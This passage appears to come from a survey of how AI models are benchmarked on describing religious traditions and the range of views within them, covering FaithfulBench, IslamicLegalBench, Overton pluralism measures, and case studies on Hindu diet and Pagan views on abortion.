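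The averages also hid disagreement between models. Buddhism's average was close to neutral only because some models strongly favoured it and others strongly disfavoured it.

The choice of categories limits what the test can detect. Hindus and Buddhists have one category each, while Christians have three: Catholics, evangelical Protestants and mainline Protestants (members of older and generally more liberal churches). The researchers list Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses separately, as "minority religions". Both groups consider themselves Christian, so this choice of categories takes a position on who counts as Christian.

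Israelsen and colleagues recommend testing finer divisions and folk traditions. Their method would suit decentralised traditions because a researcher could compare a model's advice to a Heathen drawn to Wicca with its advice to a Wiccan drawn to Heathenry, without having to settle what either group believes. However, a model that described both groups equally badly could still pass.

### A standard for each tradition

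*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) provides an answer key for each of its 555 scenarios, which come from eight traditions, one of them secular philosophy. In each scenario, a person asks for advice about a dilemma, then pushes back against the answer. The key cites the tradition's respected texts and states what faithful advice would be. Two models use it to score the conversation from −1, for advice that goes against the tradition, to +1, for advice that a wise member would endorse.

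The researchers tested five models under three conditions: no information about the user's faith, one line saying that the user was a practising member, or a one-page guide to the tradition. For Sunni Islam, the average score after the pushback was −0.05 with no information, +0.45 with the single line and +0.68 with the guide. For Buddhism, the scores were +0.49, +0.67 and +0.85. Much of the problem was therefore that models gave secular advice by default, even when they could do better.

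Each tradition needed a text that most of its members respect, and a way of handling questions on which they disagree.

| Tradition | Main text | How the builders handled disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sunni Islam | *Riyad al-Salihin*, a 13th-century collection of hadith | Chose a text that all the legal schools read, to avoid live disputes |
| Eastern Christianity | Sayings of the early desert monks and nuns | Name the dispute and take no side |
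| Judaism | *Mesillat Yesharim*, an 18th-century work on ethics | Refer the user to their own rabbi |
| Buddhism | The *Dhammapada* | Keep to shared teachings, with school-specific texts where a scenario needs them |
| Taoism | The *Tao Te Ching* | Note where readings differ and don't choose |

Taoism is the closest of these to a decentralised tradition. The builders acknowledge that it has a central text but no central authority to decide the right reading. They limit guidance to shared teachings, which seems reasonable but may affect the scores. Models did comparatively well on Taoism and Buddhism even without being told the user's faith. Kadous and colleagues suggest this is because these traditions seldom require anything that conflicts with secular counselling. Another possible reason is that the shared teachings require less than any particular school would.

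Three of the banks, those for Sunni Islam, Judaism and Catholicism, have been audited, each by one reviewer with expertise in the tradition. Each reviewer was also one of the benchmark's authors and checked a sample of ten scenarios. These audits can catch mistakes, but they can't show whether other Jews or Muslims would accept the guidance.

### The Protestant case

Protestants share a Bible of 66 books but no common standard for interpreting it. Kadous and colleagues first wrote 100 scenarios covering six denominational families, with one guide for all of them. Even when models had the guide, their average score ranged from +0.79 on Lutheran scenarios to +0.32 on Methodist ones, a large gap that a single Protestant score would have hidden. The researchers concluded that they were measuring which denomination the guide resembled, and excluded all 100 scenarios from the results. Some of the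 gap may have come from harder Methodist scenarios, since each family had only about 17 on average.

The researchers then wrote 50 ordinary pastoral questions and produced seven answers to each, one per tradition: Lutheran, Reformed, Anglican, Baptist, Methodist, Pentecostal and Anabaptist. Each answer could draw only on texts that its tradition considers authoritative. Two models compared the answers blind, and a third settled disagreements.

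| Comparison of the seven answers | Share | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same concrete advice | 78% | 39 |
| Different emphasis only | 6% | 3 |
| Different advice | 16% | 8 |

The advice differed mainly on the use of force, oaths, and rules about the body, the calendar, money and the household. From the 39 questions where the advice was the same, the researchers dropped one that no tradition addressed and two on which a review found that mainline and evangelical Protestants disagree. The remaining 36 became the Protestant part of FaithfulBench.

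The last two exclusions expose a weakness in the comparison. Living Protestants disagree on those questions, even though seven sets of official texts agreed on them. The mainline-evangelical split often divides a single tradition. For example, the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America and the more conservative Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod both look to the Book of Concord but disagree about a good deal. Kadous and colleagues noted such disagreements without resolving them.

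### What the agreed questions leave out

A benchmark that scores only agreed questions doesn't penalise a model for giving Methodist advice to a Methodist, but it also can't detect advice that contradicts the user's own denomination. For example, Anabaptist confessions tell believers such as Mennonites not to swear oaths, whereas the Westminster Confession, which Presbyterians follow, allows lawful ones. A model could tell every Protestant witness to swear the oath in court without losing marks.

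Kadous and colleagues accordingly call the Protestant score an upper bound on how well a model serves any particular Protestant. A rough calculation shows how much difference the missing questions could make. Models with the guide averaged +0.82 on the agreed questions. Suppose that 16% of the questions a Protestant asks are disputed, that the models score +0.82 on the rest, and that on every disputed question they give advice contrary to that person's tradition, scoring −1. The average falls to

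0.84 × 0.82 + 0.16 × (−1) ≈ 0.53.

If the models instead always gave advice from that person's own tradition, the average would rise to about 0.85. The score could therefore rise above the published figure, but it could also fall much further below it.

The 78% describes only the 50 questions that the researchers wrote, and questions about infant baptism or the ordination of women would have produced less agreement. Even if the 50 were a random sample of some larger set, the share in that set could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%.

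A more serious problem is that one model family wrote all seven sets of answers and then judged how similar they were. A model that underestimates how much Protestants disagree would write similar answers for all seven and might then overlook the differences that remained. Blind comparison doesn't help, because the answers may already omit the differences. A good check would be to have theologians from each tradition independently answer a sample of the questions.

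The researchers also needed evidence that the 36 questions represent Protestants in general, so they compared the questions with the National Association of Evangelicals' Statement of Faith and the Lausanne Covenant, a 1974 international evangelical declaration. Their expert reviewer objected that mainline Protestants wouldn't accept these documents as representative. The objection is sound, because agreement with two evangelical statements can't show that a question is uncontroversial among Protestants who reject parts of them. Checking a list of Pagan beliefs against two Wiccan documents would be the same mistake.

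Excluding disputed questions is easier to defend in a benchmark of advice than in one of description. The Protestant guide refers these questions to the user's own church, which is sensible for someone deciding whether to take an oath. But a curious outsider who asks what Protestants think about oaths wants to know how they disagree, so "ask your church" is useless to them. The eight questions that Kadous and colleagues left out would be the most valuable for testing whether a model can describe Protestantism.

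### Seven schools of Islamic law

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) preserves disagreements within Islamic law by tying questions to particular texts. An Islamic law expert read 38 legal works from seven schools, including the four main Sunni schools, and wrote 271 questions and answers, which the researchers expanded into 718 test items. One question is about the *salam* contract, in which a buyer pays now for goods that the seller delivers later. It is what conditions Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, set for the contract according to a named book, rather than what Islam requires. The correct answer is six conditions, regardless of what other jurists thought.

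The best of the nine models, GPT-5, answered about 68% of the items correctly and gave fabricated or false content in 21%. It was much better at explaining the reason for a ruling (78%) than at listing a school's exact conditions (47%), so an assistant can sound well informed about a strand while getting its position wrong. All nine models are now more than a year old.

The researchers also asked 51 questions with false premises. One treated a famous Hanafi work as an example of the rival Maliki school's methods, and another claimed that Abu Hanifa set eight conditions for a *salam* contract. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the second claim and supplied extra conditions to fill the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 92% of the false premises when the prompt included worked examples, whereas GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86%. An assistant that attributes views to strands of a tradition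 needs to be able to challenge false premises, because users will often attribute a view to the wrong strand.

Testing schools separately can reveal differences that an overall score hides. Elmahjub and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, FiqhQA, on which GPT-4o scored 56% for Hanafi rulings and 37% for Maliki ones. They think this is probably because the training data contains more Hanafi material. A Maliki user who knew only GPT-4o's overall score in English, 46%, would expect better answers than they were likely to get.

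IslamicLegalBench tests little of what an assistant needs when a user asks about Muslims in general. Only five of its 718 items require a comparison between schools, and the researchers' example contrasts Abu Hanifa with his student Abu Yusuf, who belonged to the same school. Each of the five items is worth 20 percentage points, so the scores on this task mean very little. The test also supplies the name of the book and school, whereas many users won't say which school they follow. For that situation, Elmahjub and colleagues cite Malaysian scholars who want AI systems either to state which legal tradition they are using or to present several.

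About a quarter of the books the researchers chose are from the Hanafi school, and two are from the small Zahiri school. The researchers attribute this to what libraries have digitised and don't claim that it shows each school's importance. A separate score for each school would make the imbalance less of a problem, since a benchmark builder wouldn't have to decide how much the Zahiris should count towards a single Islamic score.

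### How specific a standard should be

Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, argue for judging answers by a particular tradition's standards. Several of them work for Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. They tested 20 models on 807 questions about seven areas of life, including health, money, relationships and faith. The average score was 78 out of 100 by a general standard of well-being and 61 by a Christian one. Scores fell by 31 points for faith but only 5 for health.

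One of their examples is a question about forgiving a friend. An answer that recommends forgiveness because it helps the injured person heal does well by the general standard and badly by the Christian one, which favours recommending forgiveness because God has forgiven us. A general benchmark treats this difference in reasons as unimportant. Skytland and colleagues argue that this is itself a moral position, which a benchmark's designers should state openly.

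That argument is persuasive, but the 17-point fall is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers didn't tell the models that the user was a Christian, and the Christian standard rewards explicitly Christian reasoning. A Hindu user could reasonably object to the higher-scoring answer. In FaithfulBench, telling models that the user was a practising Protestant raised their score from +0.05 to +0.58. The models might likewise regain many of the points they lost on the Christian benchmark if they were told that the user was a Christian.

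Skytland and colleagues also don't extend their argument to differences among Christians. They base their standard on the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement that Catholic, Orthodox and many Protestant churches accept, and leave out subjects without a wide Christian consensus, such as the sacraments and church government. Like the Protestant part of FaithfulBench, their benchmark covers only shared beliefs. But by the reasoning that a general standard conceals what is distinctive about Christians, a Christian standard also conceals what is distinctive about Methodists. The researchers plan to examine denominational differences in future versions.

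Repeating this step for every subgroup would eventually require a standard for each believer. A practical place to stop is where dividing further no longer changes the answer. Lutherans and Baptists can share a standard for questions about comforting a grieving friend but need separate ones for questions about baptising a baby.

### Applying these methods to Hindus and Pagans

FaithfulBench's eight traditions include neither Hinduism nor Paganism. Kadous and Olsen write that extending their method to another religion requires "a comparable canonical source and qualified reviewers". Parts of Hinduism could meet that requirement. Shankara and Madhva both wrote commentaries on the Upanishads and the Bhagavad Gita, so a benchmark could test models on Advaita and Dvaita separately, as Elmahjub and colleagues did with the schools of Islamic law. But most Hindus in Pew's survey of India didn't identify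 with a sect, so such a test would measure a model's knowledge of Hindu theology much better than its ability to describe most Hindus.

Scoring only agreement would be difficult for another reason. Adding a strand to the comparison can never increase the share of questions on which every strand agrees, and it will usually reduce it. Suppose that each strand has the same independent chance of giving the common answer. If seven strands all agree on 78% of questions, then *n* strands will all agree on a share of

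0.78^(*n*/7),

which is about 49% for 20 strands and 17% for 50. Real strands influence one another, so the decline would probably be slower. Even so, a tradition with dozens of strands might have few agreed questions left.

The questions Pagans agree on might also have little to do with Paganism. Wiccans, Druids and Heathens would probably all advise a user to keep promises and treat the natural world with care, but so would most Christians and humanists. A model could score well on them without knowing anything about Pagan religions.

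Some Pagan organisations have published texts that a benchmark builder could use, such as the Pagan Federation's principles, but none has the authority for solitary and eclectic Pagans that the Westminster Confession has for a Presbyterian church.

The builder would also have to decide which groups to compare. If the list included the Asatru Folk Assembly, the question of whether anyone may become a Heathen would count as disputed and be dropped from the benchmark. If the list contained only inclusive groups, the question would stay in with the answer "yes". Either choice affects the result, and a reader who sees only the final score wouldn't know about it.

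A benchmark of description could avoid some of these difficulties if its answer key described the disagreement. For the question about joining, the correct answer would be that inclusive Heathens welcome anyone, that folkish groups require northern European ancestry, and that nobody has a reliable count of either. Members of each strand could check the sentence about their own group. The builder would still have to choose the strands, but wouldn't need a Pagan confession of faith or a question on which all Pagans agree.

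## Measuring whether an answer covers the range of views

An answer that describes a disagreement can still leave out a view or make a rare view look common. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who want AI systems to reflect human disagreement instead of averaging it away, have developed measures of both errors. They mostly study public opinion on politics and morals, but their measures can also apply to the beliefs of a tradition's members.

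### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguished three ways for a model to deal with disagreement:

- Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.
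- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that somebody has requested, such as a school of philosophy.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the members of some population do.

Suppose 100 users ask about God and the model's reference population is India's Hindus. A distributionally pluralistic model would tell about 61 of them that there is one God with many manifestations, and about seven that there are many gods. That would help a researcher who wanted to simulate a survey. But each user sees only one reply, so none would learn that Hindus disagree.

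Steerable pluralism suits a question such as "What did Madhva teach about the self?", which has one faithful answer. Sorensen and colleagues point out that members of a population can disagree with each other, and that an Overton window may then be the better approach. A question about a group, such as Hindus, therefore calls for a single answer that covers the range of views within the group.

For this purpose, the Overton definition needs to be adjusted to include views because members hold them, whether or not anyone else finds them reasonable. A filter for reasonableness might remove folkish Heathens from an account of who may become a Heathen, which would make the account wrong. The answer should also include how common each view is. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined window can create false balance. They suggest stating how much support each view has, though they noted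 in 2024 that models were bad at this.

An assistant that gives everyone much the same answer may still tell each user about several views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, re-examined the loss of variety in models' answers after alignment training. They concluded that the models had largely stopped producing irrelevant material and had begun to combine in one longer answer what a base model would spread over several.

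### The Overton benchmark

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many people's views a single answer represents. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity and balanced by political party. Fifteen of the 60 questions were on political issues, and the other 45 were on subjects such as family, work and whether there is life after death.

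Each participant answered three questions. For each one, they wrote a short statement of their own view and voted on at least ten other people's statements. They also read answers by eight models and rated each from 1 to 5 on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?"

The researchers used the votes to sort participants into clusters of people who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and treated each cluster as a viewpoint. The groups were fairly coherent. On average, people approved of 85% of the statements by members of their own cluster that they voted on, and 49% of those by outsiders. An answer covered a viewpoint if the cluster's average rating was at least 4. For each question,

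coverage = viewpoints that the answer covers / viewpoints that participants hold.

A model's score is its average coverage across the questions. A weighted version weights each viewpoint by its share of participants. On gun control, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of six viewpoints, for a coverage of 0.33. One of the two was the majority view, so the model's weighted coverage was 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

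The table gives the scores after a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions.

| Model | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.43 |

Answers that satisfied only the largest cluster on each question would have a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. If a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the eight models covered it, coverage would still be only 0.69.

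The unweighted scores probably make the models look worse than they were. Only about 60 people answered each question, and the method allowed clusters of one person. On gay conversion therapy, it produced 13 clusters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two, for a score of 0.15, but those two contained 82% of the participants. The other 11 clusters held about 11 people, so the model lost most of its marks for failing to satisfy individuals. The threshold for covering a cluster is also strict. If three members rate an answer 5 and two rate it 2, the average is 3.8 and the viewpoint counts as missing, although most of its holders feel fully represented.

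Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with another team's ratings of political slant. Models with higher coverage tended to be rated as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). The comparison included only seven models, so this could easily be chance, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A vague, centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves out anything people might object to. A blanket disclaimer about Pagans could pass a test of neutrality for the same reason.

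### How well an automated judge agrees with people

Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them on the 15 political questions. For each prediction, they gave it the participant's own statement and that person's ratings of the other seven models' answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 error from averaging the person's seven other ratings.

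The researchers report a more impressive correlation, 0.88, between the rankings of models by human and predicted scores. But they replaced human ratings with predicted ones for only one of the eight models at a time, so most of the ranking could hardly change. If all eight are ranked by the published predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, mainly because the judge put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people put it seventh. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68.

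This matters for the newer models that only the judge has scored. It scored Grok 4 at 0.35, GPT-5.1 at 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.19, the lowest score of all. These models are also about a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of how assistants perform in late 2026.

### What later tests add

For *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,200 Reddit threads, split the comments into single claims, grouped similar claims and checked how many groups a model's answer included. Answers included fewer of these groups when the user revealed a belief. A user who mentions being Wiccan and then asks what Pagans think may therefore get a narrower answer than one who doesn't mention it, though the researchers didn't test that case.

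A peer reviewer objected that Mundada and colleagues mostly measured whether a view was present, not how common it was, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. The researchers agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit. The method could still be useful for Pagans, who have many online discussions but no representative survey, as long as nobody treats the most active posters as typical.

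*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer et al., 2026) compared book reviews by models and people. When prompted with different personas, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised. But all the models covered far fewer of the perspectives, which are combinations of topics like those found in a single review. A list of the beliefs most Pagans hold has the same weakness if no actual Pagan holds them all.

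Summaries also tend to favour majorities. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they considered their view a minority one. Every model's summary represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026. They found four that measured coverage of a general population's views, but none that met their criteria for measuring coverage within a country or subgroup, which is what an assistant most needs when it describes a tradition.

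### Scoring three answers about Hindus and God

Coverage ignores how common each view is, so a second measure is needed for distributional fit. Total variation distance compares two sets of proportions, P and Q, by adding up the differences between them and halving the total:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where y stands for each possible view in turn. The result runs from 0, when the proportions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. It is the share of people who would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other.

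The Pew Research Center's full table for India's Hindus can serve as the target. In it, 61% believed in one God with many manifestations, 29% in only one God and 7% in many gods. Another 2% did not believe in God, and about 1% didn't answer.

Take three possible answers to "What do Hindus believe about God?" The first reports only a belief in many gods, the second reports only the majority view, and the third gives equal space to the three views that Pew offered. If the space given to a view stands for the share of Hindus who hold it, the distance for the majority view alone is

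½ (0.39 + 0.29 + 0.07 + 0.03) = 0.39.

| Answer | Distance from Pew's shares | Coverage of the three views |
|---|---|---|
| Many gods | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Majority view alone | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Three views, equal space | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The last two answers score almost equally well on total variation distance. Equal space makes belief in many gods look nearly five times as common as it is, and this error nearly cancels the benefit of including everyone. Coverage separates them sharply, because one mentions a single view and the other mentions all three. But coverage gives the first two answers the same score, while total variation distance separates them because one describes the view of 61% of Hindus and the other the view of 7%.

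A fourth answer shows that an answer can have a small distance and still omit a view. Suppose an assistant reports that 61% of Hindus believe in one God with many manifestations and the other 39% in one God alone. This answer's distance is only 0.10, much smaller than that of the answer giving each view equal space, but it leaves out the Hindus who believe in many gods. An answer that gave all three views with Pew's percentages would do well on both measures.

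An accurate national answer can also be wrong about a region. In the Northeast, 56% of Hindus chose only one God and 37% chose one God with many manifestations. Pew's national percentages differ from the Northeast figures by a distance of about 0.27. Wu and Bodhwani give a more extreme invented example, in which 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an option. A model that swaps the two figures gets the overall average right but is at a distance of 0.6 from the correct figures for each group.

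Both measures depend on the list of views. Pew didn't offer the view that ultimate reality is impersonal as an option, so an answer could get a perfect score without mentioning it. Treating a view's share of the text as a claim about how many people hold it is also a simplification, since a reader who sees three paragraphs of equal length may not conclude that each describes a third of Hindus. A better test would be to have people who know little about Hinduism read the answer and estimate what percentage of Hindus hold each view.

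### Which minority views must appear

A tradition may have too many strands, say fifty, for an answer to include them all. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has a rule for such cases called justified representation. Suppose an answer has room for k statements about a tradition with n members. If at least n/k members would all accept the same statement, the answer must include something that at least one of them accepts. So an answer with room for five statements can't leave a fifth of the members entirely unrepresented if they all accept some statement in common.

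Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, developed a stricter version. It assigns each of n people to one of k statements, with about the same number of people for each. A group of n/k people has a complaint if they would all rate a single other statement at or above a certain level and all rate their assigned statements below it. The researchers collected 100 Americans' opinions on abortion policy and used a language model to help condense them into five statements. Of 100 other people shown the statements, 84 felt that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

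In Pew's survey, 29% of respondents believed in only one God. Because that is more than a quarter, the rule guarantees their view a place in any answer with room for at least four statements. Belief in many gods, at 7%, is guaranteed a place only if there is room for at least 15. The rule sets a minimum, so a shorter answer can still include the smaller group's view, and it should here because there are only three views to describe.

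*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that a couple of popular opinions may satisfy the basic rule, leaving the choice of the remaining statements unrestricted. This would happen with seven statements about Hindus, because the two most common views already cover 90% of Hindus. The stricter version prevents this but can produce redundant statements. It would assign about four of the seven to the 61% majority, and readers learn little from four versions of one view. For a description, the basic rule works better if the answer also includes how common each view is.

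The rule protects only people who would accept a common statement. Eclectic Pagans could be half of a tradition and still get no protection from it, because they may not share a statement about the gods. The rule also requires knowing how many people hold each view, and nobody has those numbers for folkish and inclusive Heathens. And a view can matter to a user however few people hold it, as the folkish position does to someone who wants to join a Heathen group.

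### A checklist for answers about a group

These measures can be combined with checks on accuracy and usefulness.

| Check | How to test it |
|---|---|
| True attributions | Compare each claim about who holds a view with a source |
| Coverage | Divide the views that the answer represents by the significant views in the group |
| Proportion | Use total variation distance, or, where no figures exist, look for evidence behind words such as "most" |
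| No invented strands | Divide the real views in the answer by all the views in it |
| Insider recognition | Ask members of each strand whether the description of their own view is accurate |
| Usable length | Set a word limit and test what readers understood |

Wu and Bodhwani measure invented strands with validity, the share of an answer's views that are real. They argue that coverage should be paired with validity because a model can raise its coverage by listing more views, including some that nobody holds. If a tradition has eight significant views and an answer gives five, of which four are real, its coverage is 0.5 and its validity is 0.8. Models tested on *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, tended to overestimate the number of viewpoints. Developers have begun to train for coverage. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*,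 Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained a small model to combine several perspectives in one answer. Training that rewarded coverage alone would encourage models to pad their answers with extra views, whether or not anyone holds them.

Attribution needs its own check because an answer can include only real views but assign them to the wrong people. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes a method that extracts what a summary attributes to each speaker, then measures whom it leaves out and whom it misrepresents. The same method would work with strands of a tradition in place of speakers. It would catch an answer that attributed the threefold law to Heathens, whereas a coverage score alone might reward that answer for mentioning the law.

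Length is harder to score, because a complete list of fifty strands would do well on most of the other checks but be useless to a beginner. A tester could give readers an answer of at most 200 words, then ask them which groups hold which views and roughly how common each view is. If readers can't say, the answer has failed, even if everything in it is true.

Averaging the six results into one score would be a mistake, because high coverage can't make up for an invented strand, or brevity for a false attribution.

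### Asking members to judge

Testing insider recognition requires human judges, who should not know who wrote each description. A Druid who knows that a paragraph came from an AI model may look harder for faults or be too easily impressed. A tester could mix a model's descriptions of Druid belief with others by Druids and outside scholars, edit them all to a similar length, and ask Druids how accurately each one states their view. The judges could also guess which descriptions Druids wrote. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a similar exercise called the "ideological Turing test", in which people try to pass as their opponents.

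Members of each strand should judge the description of their own view, and the results should be reported separately. If 95% of Wiccans and 30% of Heathens accept what an answer says about them, a combined figure would hide the fact that most Heathens do not. The panels also need to be reasonably large. If eight Heathens on a panel of ten accept a description, the true share among all Heathens could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%, even if the ten were a random sample.

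Choosing the judges is harder than running the test. A tester who recruits through organisations will miss solitary Pagans and anarchists who avoid organisations, and one who recruits scholars will get people who recognise careful theology better than most worshippers do. Most Hindus in India don't identify with a sect, so a panel of Vaishnavas, Shaivas and Shaktas would leave them out.

Disputes over who belongs to a tradition also affect the choice of panel. Social anarchists may object to any panel on anarchism that includes anarcho-capitalists. A tester can partly avoid this problem by asking anarcho-capitalists to judge only the description of anarcho-capitalism, without deciding whether they are anarchists. Both sides would still have to judge the sentence that reports their dispute.

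Poole-Dayan and colleagues' method groups people by their votes instead of starting with named strands. This would suit a question about what Pagans take the gods to be, since hard polytheists, Jungians and non-theists can all belong to the same strand. Named strands are more useful for a question about who may join. Either way, the tester has to decide whom to invite and how much agreement is enough. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) describes averages, majority labels and thresholds as governance decisions, so a tester should publish those decisions along with the scores.

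Members of a group should judge only the sentences that describe their beliefs. A tester should check statements about the group's age, size or membership rules against evidence, because members may reject accurate statements.

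## The same question answered in different ways

"Do Hindus eat meat?", "What do Pagans think about abortion?" and "What do anarchists think about voting?" are similar questions, but the evidence available to answer them is very different. Several large surveys have asked people in India what they eat. On Pagans' views of abortion, there are statements from organisations and one small, imprecise poll. On anarchists' views of voting, there are mainly essays and a few historical episodes. An assistant can therefore answer the question about Hindus in more ways than the other two.

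### What Hindus in India eat

In the Pew Research Center's survey of India, 44% of Hindus called themselves vegetarian. Another 39% ate meat but avoided certain kinds or didn't eat it on certain days, and the remaining 17% reported no limits. Vegetarians made up 71% of Hindus in the North, 61% in the Central region and 57% in the West, but only 30% in the South, 19% in the Northeast and 18% in the East. Yet 83% of Southern Hindus limited meat in some way, the same share as nationally. Vegetarianism also varied by caste, from 53% of General Category Hindus to 40% of those from lower castes and tribes.

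According to Data For India's *Meat consumption in India*, a government health survey in 2019–21 found that a little over three-quarters of Hindus aged 15 to 49 ate meat, fish or eggs. Pew's results would suggest 56% at most. Pew let people decide what "vegetarian" meant, whereas the health survey asked how often they ate each food.

Eggs may not be the main explanation for the gap. *'Provincialising' Vegetarianism* (Natrajan and Jacob, 2018) analysed an older consumption survey and found that leaving eggs out of the definition made little difference to the results for most states. About 42% of Hindus in that survey reported no meat, fish or eggs in the previous 30 days, which is close to Pew's figure. In a 2005–06 health survey, only 28% of Hindus said they never ate these foods. Some Hindus who call themselves vegetarian may therefore eat meat occasionally. Natrajan and Jacob also argue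 that people over-report vegetarianism because it carries prestige, and under-report eating beef because admitting it can be dangerous.

Indian politicians argue about these numbers. Deccan Chronicle's *80% Of Indians Are Non-Vegetarian* (2026) reported that the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi posted that figure in September, a day after Prime Minister Narendra Modi gave an all-vegetarian dinner for visiting leaders. The health survey supports Gandhi if fish and eggs count as non-vegetarian. In Pew's survey, only 61% of Indians said they weren't vegetarian. An assistant that quotes either figure needs to explain what the survey asked. It should also look for newer results, since NDTV's *India has recorded progress in health, nutrition and social development* reported that the government released another round of the health survey in May 2026.

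### Six answers about Hindus and meat

| Form | Answer to "Do Hindus eat meat?" |
|---|---|
| Generic statement | "Hindus eat meat but not beef." |
| Blanket disclaimer | "Hinduism is very diverse, and practices vary from person to person." |
| Survey shares | "In a survey of India in 2019–20, 44% of Hindus said they were vegetarian, and another 39% limited meat in some way." |
| Map of strands | "Hare Krishnas avoid meat, fish and eggs because they eat only food they have offered to Krishna. Many Shaktas in Bengal eat goats they have sacrificed to the goddess Kali. Some Dalits eat beef, partly in protest against caste rules." |
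| Common ground, then splits | "Most Hindus in India limit meat somehow, and few report eating beef. They divide over whether to give up meat altogether, largely by region and caste." |
| Question back | "Are you cooking for someone, or asking about Hindus in general?" |

The generic statement is easy to remember and would correct a user who thought all Hindus were vegetarian. Its second half is also fairly safe numerically. In the consumption survey, 1.4% of Hindus reported consuming beef or buffalo meat, and even if the true share were several times higher, it would still be small. But a host who relied on the first half could serve chicken to a vegetarian, because the statement leaves out that vegetarian Hindus are common.

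The disclaimer's only real advantage is that it contains no errors. It would be just as true of Buddhists or followers of any other large religion, so the user learns nothing about Hindus or meat.

Survey percentages are precise and easy to check, and they stop the assistant from exaggerating. But they don't show why anyone avoids meat, and 44% is a poor guide to an individual, since a guest from Rajasthan is much more likely to be vegetarian than one from Kolkata. Quoting the figure without the survey's definition of "vegetarian" also makes the evidence look more settled than it is.

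A map of a tradition's strands supplies the missing reasons and shows whose rule is whose, which readers sometimes need to know. AsiaNews' *The myth of vegetarian India* describes a plan by West Bengal's new government to hand school meals to the Hare Krishna movement, ISKCON, which intends to drop eggs from the menu. Fewer than one Hindu in five in eastern India is vegetarian, so ISKCON's rule is not the local Hindu norm. A map of sects is limited, though, because most Hindus in India don't identify with one. Using castes instead would help only a little. Natrajan and Jacob cite a survey in which about a third of Brahmins weren't vegetarian, and Kashmiri, Bengali and Konkani Brahmins are well known for eating meat or fish. A map also makes a small strand look as big as a large one unless the assistant adds how common each is.

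For this question, the best default is to start with the common ground and then give the main splits. This gives the reader a definite answer and shows where people disagree. It works here because the surveys found common ground. If they hadn't, an assistant might supply a plausible claim that none of them tested, such as "all Hindus respect animal life".

Asking the user a question makes sense when the right answer depends on something only the user knows. When the user just wanted to know about Hindus, asking is evasive and makes them send another message. The assistant can usually avoid this by answering briefly before it asks.

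### Pagans and abortion

In June 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected a right to abortion since 1973. The Wild Hunt published statements from Pagan organisations that condemned the ruling, but for different reasons:

- The Aquarian Tabernacle Church, which is Wiccan, appealed to reincarnation. It held that an aborted baby would eventually find a home in the womb of a parent who wanted it.
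- The Troth argued that nobody may use another person's body without consent, and that the ruling gave pregnant people less control over their bodies than a corpse has.
- Forn Sidr of America, another Heathen group, pointed to self-determination in the Norse sagas and to the tradition of the Allthing, an assembly.
- Ár nDraíocht Féin, the Druid church, based its case on sovereignty over one's own body, while allowing that its members might differ about individual choices.

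Other organisations took the same side. The Wild Hunt's *Pagan Community Notes* (2022) carried a protest from the national council of the Covenant of the Goddess. CUUPS's *Reproductive Justice and Violence Against Women* is a resolution by Unitarian Universalist Pagans supporting choice. Stone Circle Wicca called access to abortion essential to its religious beliefs. The Troth returned to the subject in *Abortion and Heathenry* (2023), which opens with the organisation's leader expressing shock at the ruling.

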